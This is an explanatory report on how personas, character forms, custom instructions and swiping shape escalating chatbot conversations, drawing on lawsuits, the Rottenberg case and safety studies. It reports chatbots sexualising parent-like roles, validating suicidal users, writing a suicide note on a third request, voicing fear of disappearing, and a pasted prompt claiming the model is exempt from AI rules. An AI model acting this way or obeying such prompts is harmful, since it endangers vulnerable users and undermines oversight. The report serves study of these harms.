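# User-written personas, custom instructions and regenerated replies in escalating chatbot conversations

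## How a chatbot reply is produced and what the user can change

Chatbots built on large language models write by continuing text, and their users supply much of that text. This makes a harmful conversation hard to interpret afterward. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In his messages, Garcia saw a character on the companion service Character.AI conduct a sexual relationship with a child and, at the end, ask him to come home to her. The company said he had rewritten some of the character's lines himself, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*.

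### From context to reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes all the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) expresses this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

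The same message can therefore get different answers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after "I had an awful day" the model gives "I'm" a probability of 60%, "Tell" 30% and "Again" 10%. Three replies in ten will open with "Tell" and probably go on to ask about the day. One in ten will open with "Again" and may well be sarcastic. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long reply is extremely unlikely, even when replies with a similar meaning are common. The exact wording of a shocking line in a log is therefore a matter of chance, but the model may be likely to produce something with the same meaning.

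SillyTavern is a roleplay interface that users connect to a model of their choice. Its help page, *Chatting*, describes a panel that lists the alternatives at each point in a reply, with their probabilities. The panel covers only the latest message, and the program does not save the probabilities, so a stored chat does not record how likely its replies were.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot's reply need not reveal something it had in mind all along. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and has it name the object. The user then regenerates that last reply, which means asking for another reply to the same message. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, because it never picked one at the start. They allow an exception for a system that records its choice in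 hidden notes. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and one that kept those notes in its context could stick to its object.

On their account, a chatbot carries on whatever character fits the text so far. The company's opening text sets up that character, and the conversation then extends or overwrites it, so a user can lead the chatbot into a quite different role, "deliberately or unwittingly". The novels and screenplays in the training data are full of love triangles, so with suitable prompting the chatbot will play the rejected lover. The paper is mainly about raw models, before a company trains them further on human ratings to make them polite and safe. That training changes the probabilities of different replies a great deal, but the chatbot still picks its reply at random according to those probabilities.

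### What the model reads

When a user types "Did you miss me?" to a character on a companion service, the service builds a longer text around the message and sends all of it to the model. The user never sees most of this text.

The company's own instructions usually come at the top, in the system prompt. Willison (2025) quotes lines from Anthropic's system prompt telling Claude that it need not apologise to someone who is needlessly rude to it. A sample template in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of a Character.AI engineering post, starts by giving the model its character's name and telling it to be helpful and never harmful.

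Next is the character definition, the fields from which a companion service builds a character. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting; a tagline, a description and a longer free-form definition are optional. The greeting sets the scene for both the model and the user. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found long descriptions on only 33% of the characters they collected and definitions on 4%. For most characters, then, the creator wrote an opening and the model improvised the rest. According to Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who submit models to the companion app Chai, one model may drive millions of characters that differ only in their names, personalities and sample conversations.

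Many services also insert what the user has written about themselves. Charsnap, a roleplay service, places this between the sample dialogue and the character's first message. Services tend to call this self-description a "persona" too, but here a "user-written persona" means text that tells the chatbot who to be.

Saved memory comes next in many designs, followed by the earlier messages and finally "Did you miss me?". On a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, the user's custom instructions, which are standing text saved in the settings, take the place of the character definition.

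All of this has to fit within the limited amount of text the model can read at once. SillyTavern warns that with a model limited to 2,048 tokens, a character definition of 1,000 tokens cuts the chatbot's memory of the conversation in half. Current models can read far more, but a companion chat can run for months. When space runs out, services drop or condense old messages, so the model may no longer receive a line that the user can still scroll up to.

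The company can still step in after the model starts writing. Kieserman and colleagues report that Character.AI users complain that its filter stops replies midway. A reply that isn't blocked becomes part of the context, and the next reply builds on it.

### The user's controls

The user first chooses a service, then one of the models the company makes available. In 2026 Character.AI dropped several models that users liked in favour of a set called Pipsqueak 2, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. SillyTavern users have much more choice, because the interface works with many companies' models and with models that people run on their own computers.

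Anyone can make a character on Character.AI and let others talk to it, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, so the person in the chat has often written none of the character's persona. On general chatbots, users normally write the persona themselves or paste in somebody else's. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, some participants specified their companion's traits through custom instructions, while others preferred to discover the companion gradually as they talked.

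Custom instructions apply to every chat. They can be up to 1,500 characters long on ChatGPT's cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Character.AI has a rough counterpart. Users can pin messages that they want a character to retain, and they can correct the details about characters that a feature called Facts collects automatically, Blockchain News reports.

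Every service lets users write their own messages, but software sometimes writes them instead. SillyTavern has an "Impersonate" button that makes the model write the user's next line. Character.AI shows AI-generated conversation starters on a character's page, and clicking one opens a chat with it.

Both kinds of service let users regenerate replies, which roleplayers call swiping. A user who swipes enough times can get replies that the model would rarely give first. Both kinds have recently limited regeneration. Character.AI began capping daily swipes on March 18, 2026, according to RoboRhythms' blog post *Character AI Added a Daily Swipe Limit*, and offers more to paying users. ChatGPT used to let people retry any reply and edit any of their messages. It now allows both only in the latest exchange, as AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only*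 describes and as users complain in the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*. When a user edits a message, the model replies to the new wording and does not receive the old one.

Companion services and general chatbots differ in whether users can edit the chatbot's replies. Character.AI lets users change them and labels the result "edited", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Caveduck, another companion service, lets users edit or delete both their own messages and the chatbot's. SillyTavern also lets users reorder messages or hide them from the model while keeping them on the screen. ChatGPT has no button for rewriting its replies, and according to a response in the forum thread *Delete individual messages*, it has no standard way to delete a single message.

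Finally, the user can leave the conversation. Starting a new chat removes the old messages from the context, but custom instructions and saved memory usually carry over.

### A tree with one visible branch

Regenerating a reply or editing a message splits the conversation. Ably's *Edit and regenerate* describes a scheme for developers of chat software in which the new version becomes a sibling of the old one, which stays in place with everything that followed it. Repeated splits turn the conversation into a tree, and each path through it is a branch. The screen shows one branch at a time, and the model ordinarily reads only that branch.

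If a user generates three replies at each turn of a ten-turn chat and continues from a favourite each time, the model writes thirty replies, but the log on the screen shows only ten. When the model writes its next reply, its context contains those ten and no record of the other twenty.

Services differ in which messages they keep. Cloudscape, a design guide for software interfaces, describes a system that removes every message after the point of regeneration. ChatGPT keeps its branches. A reply on OpenAI's forum, reposted as *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT* (2026), explains that Chrome users can switch between versions with arrows, while users of some other browsers get a link to a separate conversation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* covers another option, which copies a conversation up to a chosen message into a new chat. In *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message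 Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, another forum user wrote that OpenAI's support staff could see old versions that customers could no longer open. If that is right, a company may hold far more of a conversation's branches than a family can see in the log.

### Escalation, steering and sycophancy

Escalation is movement over several turns towards more sexual, delusional, violent or self-destructive content. The word describes a transcript and blames nobody.

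A party steers a conversation when its contribution takes the conversation somewhere it would probably not have gone otherwise. Whether a chatbot's reply counts as steering therefore depends on what the reply is compared with. Almost any romantic reply counts if the comparison is a polite refusal, but far fewer do if the comparison is what most chatbots would have written in the same context.

The user and the model can both steer a conversation at the same time. For example, a recorded chat might escalate in 60 of 100 reruns, but in only 20 without the user's persona and 25 with the persona but a different model. Removing the persona prevents 40 escalations and changing the model prevents 35, which add up to more than 60 because many of the runs escalated only when both were present. Those escalations can't be divided between the persona and the model.

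People's reports of being steered lack any such comparison. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) followed 22 people who talked with a chatbot called Day. They set topics and enforced boundaries, and 11 of them tested the chatbot systematically, yet participants still felt it pushing the conversation forward. Kieserman and colleagues found Reddit users who complained that Character.AI's characters turned to sex or romance unprompted. One had complimented a character once and immediately received a marriage proposal. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Posts about unprompted sex or romance are good evidence that people were surprised, but weaker evidence about the cause, since the character's greeting or definition may already have pointed towards romance.

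Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Following the user's lead is not sycophantic in itself. *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for creators, warns that a character built to play a word game may go along when the user changes the subject, which harms no one, whereas going along with a delusion can harm the user. A sycophantic model that never introduces a theme of its own still steers, by the definition above, if an ordinary reply would have slowed the user down.

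### Who wrote it, what caused it, who answers for it

Arguments over a harmful log tend to merge three questions: who wrote the words, what caused the escalation, and who is responsible.

A service that stores edits can tell which lines the model generated and which the user typed, but knowing who wrote a line does not establish what led to it. A user might make one line explicit after fifty suggestive replies from the model, or a model might write every word of a violent scene that the user's persona called for. In a complaint against Character.AI, Kentucky's attorney general quotes replies from 2025 that encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the exact circumstances remain unclear. Even if the model wrote all of those lines, the quotations alone don't show what the characters' creators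 and the users had put into the context beforehand.

Responsibility also depends on facts such as the user's age and what the company could have foreseen or blocked. The Kentucky complaint states that some of the users were children, and a company may well have a duty to protect a child even from a reply that the child asked for. Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI's users disagree about who is to blame, with some posts blaming the company, some a character's creator and some whoever was chatting with it. Some creators warn in a character's greeting that they do not fully control what it will say.

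## Characters written by users

People on Character.AI usually chat with characters written by strangers. If a character is written as a jealous boyfriend and the chat turns jealous, the description is often enough to explain it. The description is a weaker explanation when the character was written as a parent or a friend and the chat turned sexual.

### Filling in the form

Character.AI's creation page allows 20 characters, including spaces, for the name, 4,096 (roughly 700 words) for the greeting, 50 for the optional tagline, 500 for the description, and 32,000 for the definition, which holds backstory and instructions. Kieserman and colleagues list these limits and the hints shown in the empty boxes. In the hint for the greeting, a neighbour knocks to say his power is out, followed by the question of why he won't leave. A creator who uses this hint starts with a slightly menacing scene.

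New characters are public unless the creator chooses otherwise. Creators can also hide the definition field of a public character, so a person may chat for weeks with a character whose instructions they cannot read. A keyword filter rejects slurs and profanity in the form, but it works unevenly. The researchers found a character whose text described it as a paedophile and reported it to the company. The character was still there several months later.

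They also tested which fields reach the model. They made 40 copies of one character, each with its age, 21, in only one of four fields. When they asked the copies how old they were, 39 gave the right age and one refused to answer. So even the tagline, which is mainly meant to help people find the character, ends up in the model's context. They then made 50 more copies with contradictory ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more ages a copy contained, the more likely it was to give one that appeared nowhere in the form.

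### The first message

Unlike the other fields, the greeting appears in the chat log as the character's opening message, above anything the person chatting has typed.

Many greetings also narrate the user's actions. One popular character is a K-pop singer who runs a company, with the user as his assistant. Before the user types anything, the greeting casts them as the subordinate in a flirtation, in which they try to complain about the workload and he smirks and replies that good girls don't talk back. People had exchanged about 25 million messages with this character when Kieserman and colleagues collected it.

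Lee and Joseph found this imbalance across the site. They collected 2.1 million English greetings and had two graduate students, who did not know the purpose of the task, each rate 300 of them. In 42.8% of the ratings, the greeting gave the user less power than the other characters, and in 16.8% it gave the user more. Lee and Joseph also used software to group greetings by theme, and one group consisted of scenes in which somebody catches the user self-harming and comforts them. Self-harm appears from the first line in a log of such a chat, so a reader could wrongly assume that the person chatting had raised it.

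The person chatting also contributes by choosing the character. Someone who clicks on "Alice the Bully", one of the ten most used characters in Lee and Joseph's data, has reason to expect an insult. But a name and a tagline reveal little about where a story will go after fifty messages, and someone who picks a therapist or a big brother is asking for much less than someone who picks a bully.

A creator can also tick a box that makes the model write a new variation on the greeting for each chat, so the model chooses the wording of the creator's premise. If the person chatting replies with one of the AI-generated conversation starters that Character.AI offers, they may have written nothing in the opening exchange.

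### What creators ask for

Kieserman and colleagues made the largest collection of these texts. Between April and August 2025 they scraped everything that 337,863 creators had entered for 5,761,412 characters. They analysed 2,468 of these characters, all in English. They chose 1,468 for having the most messages or the most likes, and drew the other 1,000 at random. Half of the popular characters had more than 28.8 million messages, while half of the random ones had fewer than 800. The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts to learn what people wanted from the characters and what went wrong.

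| What the creator's text sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The categories are broad, and one character can fall into several. "Intimate" covers a husband, a classmate with a secret crush and a character described as "flirty". Characters are usually counted under unhealthy attachment because of words such as possessive, obsessive or overprotective. Violence includes both a character who slaps the user and a mafia boss described as ruthless. The researchers add that the language is mostly not graphic. A narrower count would still include many characters whose creators built coercion or abuse into the premise. One greeting with over 23 million messages describes a partner who hits the user and then suggests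 that the two love each other anyway.

All four features are more common among the popular characters. Creators offer these scenes, and users choose them more often than the rest, though popular characters are also easier to find, which brings them more users. School settings appear in 20% of popular characters and 14% of random ones, which the researchers take as a sign of a young audience. When they collected the data, Character.AI still allowed 13-year-olds in the United States to use it.

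The researchers studied what creators wrote and did not chat with the 2,468 characters, so the table shows what creators hoped for. They leave open whether a violent text always produces a violent chatbot. It may well not, because the company's filter can block a reply that the creator's text would prompt, and a model can be more or less violent than its text.

### Platform, creator and chatter

Three parties shape each reply on Character.AI. The company trains the model, writes the hidden instructions, designs the character-creation form and runs the filter. The creator fills in the form. The person chatting, here called the chatter, picks the character, types messages and can reject replies. The creator and the chatter are usually different people on Character.AI, whereas a ChatGPT user who pastes in a persona is both the chatter and the persona's creator, or at least its importer.

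It is hard to measure exactly how often a character's writer and the person chatting with it differ, but Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of the characters in their sample, about 48,000, accounted for over 80% of all interactions. The ten most-followed creators had each made between 100 and 700 characters, and each one's characters had drawn between 216 million and almost a billion chats. Nearly all of that traffic must come from people who did not write the character. The figures leave out private characters, which people can make for themselves and scrapers cannot reach. Anyone reviewing a single troubling log still has to check who wrote the character.

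The word "user" covers both the person who wrote a character and a 14-year-old who found it in a search and typed hello. A company can therefore truthfully call a character "user-created" even if the person harmed had no part in writing it. Whatever legal status courts give such characters, the fact that a user wrote one is not evidence that the person chatting with it asked for what followed.

Users also take characters from existing fiction. After adult testers spent 50 hours talking with Character.AI's chatbots, the parents' advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) reported that many of the chatbots copy celebrities and fictional characters who appeal to children. Kieserman and colleagues found at least one character from an existing story or fan community in 39% of popular texts and 57% of random ones. The chatbot in Sewell Setzer's case played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.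 A creator who enters a famous name need not write much else, because the model has probably learned a great deal about the character from its training data, quite possibly including romances written by fans.

Character.AI's users disagree about whether to blame a bad chat on the character's creator, the person chatting or the company's model. In some of the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, users blamed creators who didn't understand how the service works. Some creators accepted this and took their characters offline to repair them, although they often had to guess how the form affected the replies. Other posters suspected the chatter, and one asked a person with an aggressive chatbot what they had done to make it act that way. Some believed that the chatbots learn from other people's conversations, which would make strangers responsible for a character's sexual behavior.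 Another speculated that the company had trained its model on fan fiction in which consent is doubtful. These are all guesses by people who cannot see inside the service. Kieserman and colleagues distinguish Character.AI from a fan-fiction site, which hosts stories that people wrote, because Character.AI's own model generates the text that may do harm.

### Tame characters that turned sexual

Some users report that a chatbot escalated in ways that contradicted the character they had written, which the character's text would not explain. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzes 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about attachment to AI companions, probably written by teenagers. The researchers selected these posts from 895,600 in 260 communities, using keywords and then a language model. One poster had set up a character as a parent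 figure and complained that the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Others had asked for comfort and received sexual advances. One reported that the chatbot continued after the poster said they were underage. Some ended up rewriting the chatbot's messages to restore the role they had asked for.

The parent case is useful because the poster had written the set-up themselves and wanted something innocent, yet by their account the chat still escalated. Kieserman and colleagues found similar complaints from people playing out family scenes with Character.AI's chatbots. They also ran into the problem in their own test of the form. When one of them asked a copy of the test character its age, it replied in broken, slightly flirtatious English that it was not too old for the researcher.

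These reports can't show how often this happens. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment, overuse and distress, so people with dull and harmless chats are mostly missing. The language model that screened the posts estimated each poster's age from clues such as mentions of school. The quotations give only the posters' accounts, without the character's text or the earlier messages.

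The missing text matters because some innocent-looking characters hint at romance. Kieserman and colleagues describe one that made the user the daughter of a crime boss and described him at length as tall, muscular and handsome. Another specified only that the user would be sharing rooms with some people, and what those people's sexual orientation was. Neither text mentions a romance, but a model that continues the most likely story might easily add one. This doesn't explain a romance when the poster wrote the whole character, unless they included such cues by accident.

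### One model with and without a character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared how seven models from Google, Alibaba and Nvidia answered the same test questions with and without a character. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. Some of the questions were dangerous, and others only looked dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script, which means stopping a computer program.

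At the start of a conversation, the models refused fewer of the dangerous requests and more of the harmless ones when they were playing a character. The researchers then repeated the questions at ten points in scripted conversations of over 100 rounds. As the conversations grew, the models refused more of the dangerous requests, until those playing characters behaved much like those without. The researchers suggest that the lengthening conversation dilutes the character's description, so the model gradually returns to its usual behavior.

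The character did change the model's answers, at least early on. It is less clear how much it raised the danger, because the scoring counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a failure. In one example, a model playing Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*, was asked about shooting a politician and explained how to expose the politician's poor connection with the public. The answer was silly and harmless, but it counted as a failure. Other failures were real, and some of the vampire's answers about violence were disturbing.

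The fading effect may not carry over to companion chats either. The scripted user asked interview questions or requested recipes and travel plans, without trying to steer the conversation toward anything. Someone in a romance with a vampire character writes to him as a lover every evening. Those messages and his replies stay in the context and can renew the role even as the original description loses influence. The characters did hold up better in conversations about themselves than in conversations about tasks.

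*The Assistant Axis* (2026) assigned 275 roles to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B model and measured how far each one moved the model's internal activity from its usual helpful-assistant pattern. The further a role moved the model, the more often the model complied with a harmful request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant pattern, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The model very rarely gave harmful answers when it stayed close to the assistant pattern.

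On Character.AI, the choice of character seems to make less difference, at least when a user is suicidal. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist, all running on the service's default model. A language model played six kinds of suicidal user, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and held 120 conversations of 20 turns with each character. A second model marked harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing with a hopeless belief or taking the place of professional care. The researchers counted a conversation as high-intensity if it had at least five such marks.

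The best friend reached that level in 85.0% of conversations, the bully in 86.7% and the therapist in 92.5%. The highest and lowest rates differ by nine conversations out of 120. Nearly every conversation reached that level, so this measure could hardly have shown a large difference. The characters differ a little more in the average number of marks per conversation, which was about 15 for the therapist, 16 for the friend and 17 for the bully. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with no character, averaged 2.1 and 1.4.

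The friend was not much safer than the bully, as it should have been if the creator's text were the main cause of the harm. This suggests that the main cause is something all three characters share, such as the model, the company's instructions or the fact that each of them is a character. Liao and colleagues say that their data cannot separate such causes. This kind of harm also does not seem to require a character, since xAI's Grok 4.3, tested in its ordinary form, had a high-intensity rate of 82.5%. The simulated users were already in crisis when they arrived, so the experiment measured how the chatbots responded to a dark subject, not whether they would have introduced it.

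Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" because these could inflate the rate of harm. They chose two popular companions that they considered neutral, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios. Of the replies they collected, 35.7% were harmful. Their choice excludes overtly toxic characters, but "Boyfriend" still implies a romance and "Arranged Girlfriend" a storyline.

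User-written characters may share a safety weakness that comes partly from training the underlying model for role-play. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that further training LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to play characters raised its role-play score from 21.5 to 27.6 and lowered its average score on three safety tests from 95 to 83. The trained model did not reliably refuse harmful requests, whether it was playing Gaston, the brute from *Beauty and the Beast*, or Stephen Hawking. The people who create the characters or chat with them have no say in this training. A company that wants convincing characters has a reason to do it, and the weakness is then present in the model behind every character on the service, including the kind ones.

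In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 questions to 16 character services, and on average 65.1% of the answers were unsafe. The characters could explain some of this, but an average over whole services doesn't separate their effect from the model's.

None of these researchers ran Character.AI's model without a character. An outsider can't quite do so, because the form for creating a character requires a name and a greeting. The closest test would be to put a character called "Assistant", with the greeting "Hello", through the same conversations as the friend, the bully and the therapist. If it did about as badly, the creators' texts would explain little of the harm that Liao and colleagues found. If it did far better, having any character at all would matter more than whether the character is kind.

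## Custom instructions, saved memory and pasted personas

ChatGPT has no form for creating a character. Someone who wants it to be a therapist or a boyfriend can paste a description into a chat, save one as custom instructions, or talk to it until its saved memory holds enough about them and the role. Custom instructions and saved memory last much longer than a pasted description, and the user can forget they are there.

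### Text that works after the user forgets it

A pasted persona belongs to one chat, where the user can scroll up and read it. Custom instructions are stored in the settings, outside the conversation. OpenAI's help page states that changes to them apply immediately, even in existing chats, but another answer on the same page limits updates to future conversations. If existing chats do change, a user who edits the instructions in the middle of a month-long conversation alters every later reply, and no message in the conversation records the edit.

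Suppose a user saves the line "be gentle with me and take my side" in ChatGPT after a bad week in March. In June they ask whether they were unfair to their sister. ChatGPT sends the model the March line along with the question, and the model writes a gentle reply that takes their side, whether or not they remember writing the line. They asked for such replies without having their sister in mind, and they may well read this one as a neutral opinion.

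Saved memory is harder to keep track of, because the software writes much of it. OpenAI tries to limit the problems this causes in its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, covers the version of October 29, 2026. Under that version, a model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference or use a memory merely because it has one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer accurately when they ask how it used their history. OpenAI concedes that its released models don't fully behave this way yet, so the reply a model generates to that question may be inaccurate.

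Someone who reads the chat afterwards has even less information. Viewers of a shared link do not see the custom instructions, although the account holder's data export includes them.

### What an instruction can override

The Model Spec also ranks instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sorts the company's rules by how easily a user can change them. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on contributing to direct physical harm. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. Tone and style can change in response to hints, so a model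 may start joking because the user jokes.

A persona that a user pastes or saves has the user's authority. It can make ChatGPT talk like a pirate or insult the person who wrote it, but it can't exempt the chatbot from a hard rule, because users have no power to do that. Preferences that the model infers from past chats have less authority, and KIberblick reports that they must never outrank an explicit instruction from the same level or above.

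OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among its defaults, so the line from March is a legitimate instruction, and a model that takes the user's side in June is arguably doing what the company intends. The October revision complicates this a little. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the ranking essentially unchanged from the previous version, but quotes a new passage about requests that people might regret, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise what the person has overlooked, but should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as their decision. A reply about the sister could take the user's side and still mention how the quarrel may have looked to her.

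The ranking helps assign blame because it sets out which user instructions OpenAI wants its models to resist. A model that breaks a hard rule because of a persona has failed by OpenAI's own standard, no matter who wrote the persona. But if a user's persona makes the model flatter them, OpenAI can fairly say they asked for it. OpenAI doesn't promise that its models always follow the document, explaining that training lags behind it and can never cover every situation.

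### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had left a job as a health policy analyst in Washington to travel, was anxious, sleeping badly and looking for work. Around October she pasted the full text of a therapy prompt from Reddit into ChatGPT, according to The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025). The prompt described the chatbot as the best therapist in the world, said it was not bound by the usual rules for AI, and barred it from referring her to any outside medical professional. It also required the chatbot to keep everything private, according to Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final*.

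Somebody on Reddit had written those conditions. Rottenberg's use of the prompt shows that she wanted a therapist to talk to, but it is weaker evidence that she wanted every clause in it.

She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, learned about Harry months later, when a friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop. Reiley gave the nearly 1,800-page log to reporters, who describe it in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*. Much of it consists of ordinary requests, such as for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. Rottenberg also asked for a morning routine to steady her mood, and about psychiatric drugs, their doses and their interactions. Harry answered as though it were qualified to, which enraged Reiley when she first read the answers, although she points out that her daughter had asked.

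When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot called her brave and gave her a six-step plan. Although the prompt had forbidden referrals, it advised her to talk to a therapist, ask a psychiatrist about medication, write down emergency contacts and call 988, the US crisis line. Reiley's essay for *The New York Times*, excerpted in Up@dawn 2.0's *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), also reports that Harry recommended professional support and advised her daughter to limit access to things she might use to harm herself.

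Some press coverage suggests the opposite. Scripps News wrote that ChatGPT appeared to have respected the ban, and The Times reports Reiley's complaint that Harry could not refer her daughter to a professional. NPR's account is more reliable because NPR had the log and quotes the recommendations. The complaint still makes sense if a referral means putting a patient in touch with somebody. Harry sometimes suggested seeking help but alerted no one, as RTÉ reported. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature that can notify a contact the user has chosen.

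Rottenberg had a human therapist, but she told ChatGPT that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from them. On December 14 she phoned her parents from West Virginia and said that she was about to end her life. They drove there and brought her home. Early in the new year they asked her to list what she would do for herself each day, and her thoughtful list reassured them. They later found out from the log that ChatGPT had generated it.

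She also asked the chatbot for a suicide note to her parents. It refused twice, then wrote the note at her third request. According to The Times, she had given it her own thoughts and asked it to rewrite them in a way that would hurt her family less. Her parents found the note flat and unlike her.

### What the persona explains

The prompt explains why the chatbot was called Harry and introduced itself as her personal therapist. It may also explain some of Harry's confidence in discussing drugs, though ChatGPT answers medical questions for people who haven't pasted a prompt too.

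The prompt doesn't explain the recommendations to get help, which went against it. It is harder to tell whether the prompt made them rarer. If a model would have mentioned 988 ten times without the ban but did so four times with it, a reader of the log would see only the four mentions. Finding out would require rerunning her messages without the prompt.

Nothing in the reported parts of the prompt calls for a suicide note either. The two refusals suggest that the persona had not switched off the model's safeguards, at least at those points. The third request may have succeeded because of its wording, since rewriting a person's own sentences can look like editing. The messages in between may have made the difference, or the model may have given a different reply by chance.

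The persona least explains the faults found by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit and read the log for NPR. She thought Harry responded to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind, and failed to explore why she wouldn't confide in her therapist. Reiley adds that it never assessed her daughter's risk or challenged her harsh judgement of herself. A prompt asking for the world's best therapist should, if anything, have made Harry do more of these things. Rottenberg got numbered plans much like the ones ChatGPT gives for a job search, and Reiley thinks the bullet points made them easy to ignore.

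The clauses about privacy and referrals may have affected Rottenberg more than they affected the model. They let her tell the worst and expect it to stay private. Reiley wrote that the AI "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst", and the prompt suited that impulse before the model replied.

It is also uncertain how long the prompt kept working. According to The Times, Rottenberg's messages have no dates, so readers cannot easily tell how long after she pasted the prompt a given reply came. The service may have dropped the prompt from a long chat, or she may have started a new chat without it. Even while a persona stays in the context, its effect can weaken, as it did for the models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested over 100 rounds of conversation. The Harry persona may have had little or no effect on the model by the time it wrote the note.

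Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death of her daughter, Rottenberg. But Reiley thinks that without it, Rottenberg would have revealed more to her parents, best friend or therapist, and might be alive. That argument would apply equally to a ChatGPT with no persona if Rottenberg had confided in it.

### Instructions that the chatbot helped write

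Rottenberg's persona was ready-made, but people who keep a companion on a general chatbot for months sometimes work out their instructions by talking with the companion.

*Large Language Lovers* draws on 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It also uses 13 interviews and 43 survey responses, the latter left from 502 after the researchers discarded spam and low-quality answers. None of the 13 interviewees had set out to start a romance. Three said the relationship grew out of tasks such as job applications, and four said it grew out of writing or role-play.

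Two interviewees and two survey respondents developed their custom instructions with the companion, typically saving them after a personality had emerged in conversation. Another interviewee had the companion write the instructions. Instructions saved that late can't have created the personality, but they can maintain it and carry it into every new chat.

Participants kept documents about the relationship, on the chatbot's own platform and in services such as Google Docs, so that they could restore the companion after an update or move it to another company's model. Companions also contributed to these records, and three participants described theirs as the main organiser. Some companions had asked for the records, and some had expressed a fear of disappearing. One participant's companion wrote a statement about being "wire-borne", which he keeps in case he needs reminding.

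These are recollections from people who often saw the companion as having a will of its own, and the researchers did not compare them with logs. A companion that seems to ask for a memory document unprompted may be continuing a conversation full of worry about the next update. The survey respondents ranked their own influence on the relationship first, the companion's second and the company's third.

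Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. One of them, who repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot, asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot's message described a character who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted the message into several conversations and revised it along the way. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built scaffolding for a symbolic consciousness.

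The user and the model both shaped that message. The user wanted to keep a personality and asked the model for text that would preserve it. The model wrote the text by continuing a role-play the two had already produced together. The user pasted the text in as an instruction, the model followed it, and the user then revised it based on the replies. After a few rounds, nobody could tell from the wording alone what each had contributed.

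Pasting or saving a chatbot's description of itself also gives it the user's authority. Before that, it was only an earlier reply in the context. If the user saves it as custom instructions, it carries that authority in every chat. The Spec's distinction between what a user said and what a model inferred does not help much here, because the user has now "said" something that a model wrote.

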